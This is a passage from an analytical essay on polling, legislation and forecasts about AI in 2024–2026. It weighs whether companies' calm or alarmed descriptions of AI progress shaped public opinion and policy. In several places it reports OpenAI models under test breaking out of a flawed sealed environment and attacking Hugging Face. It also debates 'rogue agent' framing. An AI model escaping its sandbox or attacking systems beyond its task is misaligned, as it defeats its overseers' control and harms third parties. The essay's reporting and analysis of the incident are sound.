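The long Pew and YouGov series in the first table stop before the most dramatic events of 2026. The Reuters/Ipsos question about AI's effect on society began in March and continued through those events. The September poll of 1,277 adults ended on the 20th, soon after the leading developers endorsed a slowdown, and 69% of respondents said they had followed that news. The Straits Times reported that 73% worried the companies were not doing enough to prevent serious harm. Fifty-five percent said a slowdown would be a good thing, and 13% said it would be a bad thing.

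The 39% who saw a negative effect on society were the most since the question began, up from 36% in August. This looks like the public responding to the warnings, but it may be chance. Suppose the August poll had the same number of respondents. The margin of error for the difference between two polls combines the uncertainty in each:

1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277 + 0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,277) ≈ 3.8 percentage points

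The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. Pollsters also weight their samples to match the population, which usually adds uncertainty. YouGov's spring survey of 1,099 people would have had a margin of error of 3 points without weighting, but YouGov reported 3.8. Even without the effect of weighting, Ipsos would have needed about 2,000 people in each poll for a 3-point change to be statistically significant.

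A record high isn't strong evidence either. If Ipsos had polled once a month from March to September and opinion had never changed, the September figure would still have been the highest about one time in seven.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults taken at the same time, from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried about people using AI to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely. Respondents preferred to slow it down, partly because most thought the United States had to compete with China and partly because they hoped for medical discoveries. A differently worded Politico poll from the same week, described in Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), found that 48% favoured pausing AI development and 31% favoured continuing it.

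The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said it was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

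Comparing that 64% with older figures can produce almost any trend, depending on the figure chosen, and none of the three comparisons below is sound. The AIMS survey, an American study of attitudes to AI and digital minds, found 49% saying "too fast" in 2023, which would imply a rise of 15 points. Pew found 63% in February 2026, which would imply no change. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, whereas AP-NORC's figures include almost no such people. Among Pew's respondents who gave an opinion, 75% chose "too quickly", which would imply that worry about the pace fell by 11 points during a summer of alarming news. YouGov got 71% in early May 2026. When it asked a similar question three weeks later, the figure was 71% among Democrats but lower among Republicans and independents (YouGov, 2026).

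Questions about extinction vary even more. In October 2026, 33% of Americans told Ipsos that there was a high risk of AI causing human extinction. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. In May 2023, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), Ipsos had found that 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation. The two Ipsos figures don't show that fear of AI almost halved, because it is much easier to believe that AI could threaten civilisation than to believe that the risk of extinction is high.

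### Why the trend can't isolate the companies' words

The change from one national poll to the next reflects the combined effect of everything that happened in between. A 2-point rise in concern could mean that gentle language lowered it by 3 points while news about jobs raised it by 5, or that the language had no effect and the job news raised it by 2. The trackers therefore rule out a reassuring effect large enough to outweigh everything else, but not a modest one.

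A modest effect would be nearly impossible to detect in polls. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, an optimistic speech reduced demand for government intervention by 2.6 points among people who had to read it carefully. Suppose one American adult in 20 read *The Gentle Singularity*, surely an overestimate, and it had the same effect on them. National demand for intervention would fall by 0.13 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, a pollster would have to interview about 2.3 million people before the essay was published and another 2.3 million afterward. The essay could also reach people indirectly, through headlines or politicians who repeat its argument. That influence might be larger, but it is harder to trace because people who absorbed the idea from the news may never have heard of Altman.

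Meanwhile, large companies had made a wave of AI-related job cuts. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) describes a poll taken after these cuts, in June 2026, in which 53% feared that AI could cost them or someone in their household a job. The share of Pew's respondents who expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years had also risen, from 64% in August 2024 to 71%. Data centres brought AI into local politics because residents disliked the noise. About two-thirds of Americans opposed building new ones by October, and candidates were arguing about them ahead of the midterm elections on 3 November.

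In July, OpenAI models under test attacked Hugging Face, and neither company knew about it at first. Until then, the danger of AI acting outside human control had been mostly hypothetical. The attack had nothing to do with how anyone described the pace of progress, and it seems a good candidate for a single event that could cause a visible jump in alarm.

Yet in August, only 36% of respondents told Reuters/Ipsos that AI's effect on society was negative, close to the 35% in Ipsos' other poll that year. Perhaps few people had heard about the Hugging Face attack, or they saw it as a story about two technology companies. It may have affected more specific fears. In October, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for AI eliminating many jobs. Without results for the same question from before July, nobody can tell how much of the concern about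 hacking came from the attack.

Party politics also influences public alarm. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern about extinction rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026 among liberals, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats considered AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Both groups had access to the same company statements, but President Trump, whom most conservatives support, called warnings about AI a hoax and opposed slowing down. Conservatives might also have become more worried if their party's leader had agreed with Altman and Amodei in September.

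### Opinion outside the United States

Data from other countries show the same turning point. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reported a 10-point rise in the share of Britons naming AI as a top threat to human survival, a question it had asked for six years. Ipsos surveys 32 countries for its annual AI Monitor. The Social Science Research Council's *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (2026) quotes its finding that attitudes changed suddenly between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT arrived, and have changed little since. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common worldwide, and that the same people often feel both.

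The international average is only a rough guide because Ipsos has not always surveyed the same countries, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) points out. The average can rise just because a country with more nervous people was added. Comparing countries within the same year avoids this problem. In both 2025 and 2026, people in the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain were more nervous and less excited about AI than people in most other places. These are English-speaking countries, so most people there could understand Altman's and OpenAI's reassurances without translation. Their nervousness is at most a hint that gentle language has not had a strong calming effect, because they also had the most access to the warnings and their countries differ from Indonesia or Singapore in many other ways.

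### Worry and priority

In a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that a quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not name AI among their top two issues.

That leaves about 2% of voters who both thought AI would probably end the human race and ranked it among their top two issues. About one in 14 of those who expected extinction ranked AI that high, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. The percentages are rounded, so the real gap could be somewhat wider, but expecting extinction seems to have made surprisingly little difference to what people cared about most.

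Some respondents may have said "likely" without believing it strongly enough to act on it. Others may have thought extinction was centuries away, or believed the danger was real but felt helpless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver who told the Associated Press that he could picture driverless trucks replacing him, also said there was nothing he could do to control AI.

Polls that ask about AI alone make it look like a much higher priority. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But they didn't have to choose between issues, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A question that allows only two choices makes respondents weigh AI against prices and health care. Jain's survey came before the Hugging Face attack and the September calls for a slowdown, so AI may have risen in voters' rankings since.

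Even voters whose top issue is AI may not know which party to vote for. About four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party would handle it better.

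## Do descriptions of pace change what governments do?

Companies' accounts of AI progress can affect policy through voters, whose worries politicians may try to answer. They can also affect it directly, when company leaders testify to lawmakers or brief officials in private.

Persuading voters is an indirect way to influence governments, because a worry has to become a priority before it makes any politician lose an election. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a gloomy speech raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. Suppose every voter heard such a speech, and 6% of the people it persuaded ranked AI among their top two issues, the same share as among the voters in Jain's report. Only about 0.4% of voters would then have changed their minds and also cared enough for it to affect their vote. Persuading officials directly requires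 reaching far fewer people, since a few committee chairs or one president may be enough, but it is harder to study because private briefings rarely leave a public record.

### Why politicians wait for an event

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a major new policy usually needs a problem that officials take seriously, a workable proposal and favourable politics at the same time. He called such moments policy windows. They close quickly, so campaigners and experts prepare proposals in advance and wait for a problem to attach them to. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, such as earthquakes and oil spills, which can open these windows. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or shows that greater harm is possible, and becomes known to the public and officials at almost the same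 time.

When a danger arrives in small steps, no single event alerts officials to it. They have to learn about it from indicators, such as METR's measurements of task length, and each new reading on a smooth curve looks much like the last. This suggests that governments will do little about a gradual danger until something visible happens, then act in a burst, using proposals already drafted. Descriptions of pace still matter after such an event, because lawmakers need to decide whether it was a fluke or a sign of things to come.

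The launch of ChatGPT provides a partial test. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022, before the launch, and 504 in spring 2023, after it. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. This 18-point rise is a real change, since only differences of up to about 6 points could easily arise by chance in samples of this size. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%.

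A product that people can try for themselves, such as ChatGPT, may have some of the same effect as a harmful event. But the second survey took place in May and June 2023, when Altman was testifying and prominent researchers were warning about extinction, so Hatz and colleagues can't separate the effect of the product from that of the warnings.

Officials' opinions also changed much more than the law did. Members of Congress introduced 181 AI-related bills in 2023, up from 88 the year before, but passed no comprehensive law. State legislators introduced 191, of which 14 became law. Most of the local officials thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to do so.

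### What Altman asked the Senate for

Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023 and May 2025. He described the pace of progress differently the second time and made different requests, but the changes were not the ones critics of gradual framing might expect.

In 2023 OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told a Judiciary subcommittee that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He suggested licensing and testing requirements for models above a certain level of capability. When Senator John Kennedy asked what he would do, Altman said he would create an agency that could grant and revoke licences (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, 2023).

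Yet he described the technology in fairly mild terms. He said it was "in its early stages" and that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature" and was good at tasks, not jobs. He called the history of technology one long revolution in which people keep finding more satisfying work. Marcus, who testified beside him, also thought AGI was not close and said it could be 50 years away.

Two years later, in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) told the Commerce Committee that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office. He recalled that his co-founder Brockman had told senators in 2016 that it was probably between 10 and 100 years away. Altman also said that progress was accelerating, and that computers, which had once needed about 20 years to beat people at a new benchmark, now needed one or two. But in his written testimony he asked for more chips, energy and data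 centres, rather than licensing, so that American AI would prevail over an authoritarian version.

| | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Early stages, with models steadily becoming more accurate | AGI within about four years, with each improvement taking less time |
| Danger | AI could "go quite wrong" | "New risk areas", but far more good than bad |
| Request | Licences, safety tests and a new agency | Infrastructure, and no rules that would slow the United States down |
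| Theme of the hearing | Oversight of AI | Winning the AI race |

At the later hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the country needed NIST, the government's standards institute, to help develop standards. Three said yes, but Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) noted the change in his stance since 2023.

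Altman asked for the strictest rules when he made progress sound slower, and for the lightest when he made it sound faster. A description of fast progress can support either request. A senator who believes AGI is four years away might conclude that the government needs to control it at once, or that the country must not let China get there first. Altman encouraged the second conclusion in his 2025 testimony.

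We can't tell from the hearings how much Altman's words influenced the senators, because the committees had chosen different themes in advance. Democrats ran the 2023 hearing, and Republicans ran the one in 2025. In 2023 at least four senators, including the Republican Lindsey Graham, supported the idea of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Senator Dick Durbin was less hopeful, saying that the Senate had been created to "slow things down". Congress did not create the agency. Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers at the later hearing were largely friendly and deferential to Altman.

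### The states acted while companies sounded calm

While Congress hesitated, three states passed laws on the most advanced AI models. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, both when the companies' language was calmest. New York's legislature had passed the bill in June, the same week Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, when OpenAI already sounded more worried.

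California requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will give large developers 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, which will start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

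The calm language therefore didn't prevent regulation, though it may have weakened the laws. Illinois's law, the strictest of the three, came after the companies had changed their tone, but it could be stricter because the state had two earlier laws to build on. The attack on Hugging Face probably doesn't explain its strictness. Illinois's regular session normally ends in May, so lawmakers had probably voted before the attack.

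Three years after OpenAI called for licensing, the federal government was opposing state rules on frontier AI because it feared that overregulation would hold back development, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

### The events and warnings of 2026

Federal policy began to shift again before any chief executive asked for a slowdown. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing such dangers. In June, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for voluntary government review before release. His administration also imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public, then lifted the controls at the end of the month. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026),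 in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, wrote that the order went further than any earlier federal intervention in the AI industry. Evidence of a dangerous ability was apparently enough to get the government's attention, even though no disaster had occurred.

The attack on Hugging Face in July was much closer to a focusing event in Birkland's sense. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, and Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models the same day, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Two bipartisan House bills followed on 23 July. The FRONTIER Act, which would require safety plans, incident reports and outside reviews, grew out of a draft its sponsors had published in early June. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system.

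Kingdon's theory predicts this kind of match between a new problem and an existing proposal, and the match need not be a good one. The Kill Switch Act covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and used an unreleased model. The attack preceded the bill by days, but the bill might not have applied to it.

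When company leaders called for a slowdown in September, Trump wrote that the idea of AI destroying the world was a "hoax". He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought rules that could bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress shouldn't rush. The timing was also bad, because the House had only one week left before its election break.

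Some senators still tried to pass AI bills. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote on theirs, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Kennedy tried to pass a narrow bill requiring companies to keep a kill switch because he thought a broader one "would be impossible" before the election, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). By the end of the month, bipartisan talks between Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had stalled, Everett and Gold reported. A Republican objection had also blocked Warner's bill, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026).

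The quickest result was a voluntary accord, which Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September. The companies agreed to have internal controls, internal checks on those controls, outside auditors, and board committees to oversee them. The accord did not commit anyone to slow down. It also had no penalties and did not specify who would choose the auditors, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) noted. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026), Blumenthal replied that companies could stop being morally bound.

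Hawley's response shows that a warning can persuade a lawmaker to act without persuading him to do what the speaker wants. He said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He wanted companies to pay for the damage their agents caused, and he rejected proposals that would let them cooperate with one another or help write the rules. "No to them colluding any further," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

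Trump's language softened considerably after September. On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The last two remarks are consistent if he meant voluntary guardrails like the accord. Despite the change in tone, companies still faced no new federal safety requirements.

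### What voters added

On 3 November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, and voters approved more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

 

The large apparent increase since June, when 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, may partly reflect how the questions were asked. The exit poll, like AP-NORC's, didn't make people choose between issues. It also combined AI with data centres, so someone angry about an electricity bill could give the same answer as someone afraid of extinction.

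Politicians responded to the cost of electricity. Shortly before the election, the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill meant to protect households from the energy costs of data centres, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Senate Democrats then blocked it because it only required state regulators to consider such protections. The safety bills had no comparable vote. Eleven parts of a broader AI package had cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

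The new majorities give Democrats control of the agenda from January, but not enough votes to make law on their own. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the party at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Even if every Democrat supported a safety bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

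### How much did urgent language accomplish?

By 4 December, members of Congress had introduced three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Several provisions resemble ideas that company leaders had suggested.

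| Proposal | Distinctive provision | Similar idea from a company |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Audits and disclosure of recursive self-improvement | Pachocki's call in September for mandatory, audited safety frameworks |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Altman's licensing proposal of 2023 |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Evaluators inside companies and possible limits on the speed of progress | Amodei's plan of September 2026 |

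*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal that auditors, governments and international bodies enforce the safety frameworks that companies had adopted voluntarily. But the FRONTIER Act already required outside reviews in July, so Pachocki's September essay can't have been the source of that requirement. The provisions on recursive self-improvement are better evidence of influence, because Representative Lori Trahan added them in November, after the companies had spent the autumn warning about it. The SAFE AI Act's limits on speed also came after Amodei's plan. The bill's sponsors may have borrowed from him or drawn the same conclusion from the attack on Hugging Face.

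The effects of the warnings and the incidents are hard to separate because the executives cited the incidents as reasons to slow down. The closest comparison is 2023, when prominent warnings without a comparable attack led to hearings and many bills, but no comprehensive federal law. In 2026, warnings and incidents together produced stronger proposals and a voluntary accord, but still no law. Urgent language probably helped shape what lawmakers proposed, but there is little sign that it overcame the obstacles to passing those proposals.

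Competition with China was one of the main obstacles to stricter rules, though it does not always favour lighter ones. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip export restrictions to the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues attribute much of the momentum to a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The scandal was sudden and visible, and was unrelated to how fast anyone said AI was improving.

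The Nvidia case also shows how much private persuasion can matter. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell powerful chips to approved Chinese customers. A study of public statements alone would miss such influence, and could also miss a company that warned of danger in public while asking for weaker rules in private, or one that did the reverse.

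Supporters of regulation have become more hopeful. Nat Purser, whose institute wants audits of all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that public engagement and new state laws had made federal rules more likely than a year earlier (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). In *The Coming AI Backlash*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that if politicians keep waiting, they are more likely to pass a hasty law after a crisis, and that such a law could fail to protect people while still damaging American competitiveness.

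Even a law that Congress passes early enough may take effect late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If the length of task that AI can do kept doubling at the rate described earlier, it would grow about 23-fold in that time.

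## Would a more alarming description serve the public better?

A law can take years to pass and another 18 months to take effect, which is a good reason to raise the alarm about AI early. But an early warning is more likely to be wrong about the timing, and people who heed a mistaken warning may ignore the next one. Alarm can also misdirect blame, leave people feeling helpless, or serve the interests of whoever raises it.

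### What false alarms cost

Researchers have looked for a "cry wolf" effect in weather warnings, with mixed results. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

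In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual rate of false tornado alarms did not predict whether people said they took shelter. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but residents believed the warnings were more accurate than that. In *Crying Wolf*, Dow and Cutter (1998) studied residents of the Carolina coast who faced two hurricanes in the summer of 1996 and found that false alarms had little influence on decisions to evacuate.

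Deaths are a more objective measure than survey answers. But Simmons and Sutter compared different places, which may also differ in ways the researchers could not measure. False alarms probably do some harm, though most people seem to tolerate a surprising number of them.

One reason may be that sheltering takes little effort. If being caught by a tornado is 1,000 times as bad as spending half an hour in the basement, it makes sense to take shelter even when only one warning in 500 is real. The same reasoning applies to AI, where some responses are far more disruptive than others. A small chance of disaster could justify making companies publish their safety tests. Halting development for years would need a much higher chance, because it would also delay new medicines.

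A law may last for decades, unlike a tornado warning, which expires within the hour. Clark worried about this in his 2024 essay on GPT-2, writing in a passage Willison quotes that forecasters who foresee a real harm often misjudge its scale, severity and timing.

Clark drew a cautious lesson for policy, which the LessWrong post *gpt2 five years on* quotes at length. "Policy is a ratchet," he wrote, because governments rarely give back power once they have it. He had come to doubt proposals for licensing AI development, shutting it down worldwide or creating new agencies to approve models. He cited as a warning the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which seemed to have discouraged reactor construction in the United States. He also warned that people who think they are saving humanity can fail to see how unpopular their ideas are, and so provoke organised opposition.

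Clark still supported one recommendation from 2019, that governments should systematically monitor AI's abilities and its effects on society. Monitoring is useful no matter when the harm arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument for much of what they call resilience.

Two years after Clark's essay, the early fear of misuse looks right about the direction. GPT-2 did no great harm, but criminals now use much stronger models for hacking. By October 2026, Clark himself wanted "unusual and serious rules" for AI and the companies building it. This need not contradict his position in 2024, when he objected to policies based on a confident guess about a distant risk, because by 2026 he had far more evidence. But his argument about the ratchet is as strong as before, because a power that governments acquire for good reasons is just as hard to take back.

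### The forecast that moved twice

*AI 2027* is the best-known alarming forecast, and Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland have kept a detailed record of how their views have changed. The table shows the dates by which they thought there was a 50% chance that AGI would have arrived. The dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo and Lifland now define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

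| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

News coverage of the January revision made it sound as if doomsday had been called off. The Irish Examiner's headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, was typical. The article contrasted the scenario's date of 2027 for AI that can code autonomously with a new estimate of the early 2030s, and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The forecasters complained that such reports compared two different statistics: the year they had once considered most likely and a newer estimate closer to the midpoint of their forecasts.

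The most likely year for AGI and the year by which it is more likely than not to have arrived can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 45% later or never. The most likely single year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50% until 2029. A reporter who compared the two dates would announce a two-year delay even though the forecast hadn't changed. In January, Kokotajlo really had pushed his date back, but by about two and a half years.

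Then the forecasts moved forward again. In February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed in their scenario. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70% to 90%. Their biggest error was overestimating how much the public would react. They had expected AI to become a more prominent concern than it did in the survey they were tracking.

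METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecasts of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculated on 10 November that AI was already making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, such a speed-up had a chance of under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. All of them now thought that an AI that could replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI that could automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

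None of these milestones has arrived, so it is too early to tell whether the forecasts are right. The latest revision also depends heavily on METR's redacted report. Still, anyone who treated the January revision as proof of a false alarm had to reconsider within months. The authors' error in August was to underestimate how fast AI was improving, whereas people usually expect alarmists to overestimate it.

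These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments or companies slow it down, powerful AI will arrive later than predicted, and the warning will look like a false alarm partly because people listened to it. Anyone giving such a warning can reduce this problem by stating the assumption alongside the date.

Exaggerating how soon the danger might arrive seems a poor strategy. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, the only date that clearly raised worry about jobs was 2060, the most distant one. A speaker who names an implausibly early year risks losing credibility and may not make people any more worried.

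### Blaming the machine

An alarming description can also protect the company responsible for a danger. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Riemer and Peter objected to talk of an "agent going rogue" because this blames the technology and "excuses OpenAI's engineering". They argue that such systems have no goals of their own, and that people supply the goal, which software around the model feeds back in at every step. They think people imagine a mind because AI writes like a person, and that this makes a security failure sound as if the AI had woken up.

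Their objection is fair but incomplete. OpenAI chose to run the test, reduced the safeguards and built a sealed environment with a flaw in it. A report that mentions only the escaping agent leaves out those decisions. But a full report would also mention that OpenAI's earlier models had stopped at such barriers, and that nobody told the newer ones to attack another company. If OpenAI had only repaired the flaw, the next model might have found another.

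People can call a model dangerous and still hold its owner responsible. Someone who knows that their dog bites has more reason to lock the gate, and courts may treat them more harshly if they leave it open. A company that warns about its own models should find it harder to claim later that an attack was unforeseeable. After the Hugging Face attack, Hawley wanted to make companies pay for the damage their agents caused, despite the talk of rogue AI.

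It is not known whether a more alarming description would persuade the public. Hou and colleagues found that describing AI in human terms barely changed readers' opinions of it, which suggests that wording may matter less than Riemer and Peter fear. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups different accounts of the same break-in, one about a "rogue agent" and the other about a company's failed test, and asking each group who should pay for the damage.

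### When fear leads to action

Frightening people can backfire if it makes them avoid the subject. According to an influential theory by the communication researcher Kim Witte, people who feel threatened try to reduce the danger if they think they can. Otherwise they try to reduce the fear, for example by denying the danger. Most research on messages designed to frighten people into action, which psychologists call "fear appeals", concerns health risks such as smoking.

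*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 127 articles covering 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by d = 0.29, a modest effect somewhat smaller than that of the lake graphs. The appeals worked better when they told people that they could do something effective, and when they asked for a single action instead of a lasting habit. The researchers identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

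Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) were more sceptical in *Threatening Communication*. They included only experiments that measured behaviour and separately varied how threatening a message was and how able people felt to respond. Just six studies qualified. A greater threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to do something about it (d = 0.31).

The two analyses disagree about whether fear works on its own, but neither shows that it generally makes people do the opposite of what the speaker wants. The smaller analysis covers only six studies, and many of the studies in the larger one measured only attitudes or intentions. The safest conclusion for someone warning about AI is that an alarming message may achieve nothing if it doesn't suggest a useful action.

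Warnings about AI often describe a danger that people can't reduce on their own, as a smoker can by quitting. A truck driver can't personally keep a superintelligence under control, as Theusch told the Associated Press. Battiston and colleagues' gloomy speech fits this pattern, since it raised demand for intervention but didn't clearly make people more willing to sign a petition. A warning might do better if it named a particular bill and explained how to contact a representative, since that would give people one easy action to take.

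Unlike most people, officials can write rules, fund testing or call a hearing, so a frightening speech might prompt them to act but only depress others.

### What each motive predicts

Companies can gain from sounding calm or alarmed. A calm description can make regulation seem unnecessary, while an alarming one can advertise how powerful a product is or help large companies obtain rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied the term to Amodei's November plan, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

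Sacks had made the case at more length in September, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduced. He told OpenAI and Anthropic to "go ahead" and slow down without asking for anything in return. He argued that because they led the field, they needed no exemption from antitrust law and no approval process that would replace product liability. If the companies refused to act alone, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He also denied in the post that METR was independent of Anthropic. He told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

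The conservative Townhall column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) added the economic argument that an audit costs roughly the same whatever a company's size, whereas liability grows with the damage its products do. The column therefore treated it as telling that Amodei's September essay asked for audits and government help with antitrust law but did not mention product liability.

Suppose a law requires companies to get an audit that costs $5 million. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year and 10% for one that earns $50 million, so the law would protect the larger company from competition. But if the law exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, no company would pay more than 1% of its revenue. The design of the law matters more here than whether an incumbent supports it.

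The table sets out what each motive would lead one to expect and compares it with the companies' behaviour in 2026.

| Motive | Prediction | Record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using calm to avoid rules | Language gets calmer as binding rules get closer | Language became more worried while Congress drafted bills |
| Using alarm to advertise | Companies stress what their models can do and keep selling them | Altman called the singularity "awesome", but OpenAI held back a finished model |
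| Using alarm to block rivals | Companies ask for rules that hurt smaller firms and do little to restrain themselves | They asked for audits and common limits, but also slowed some of their own work |
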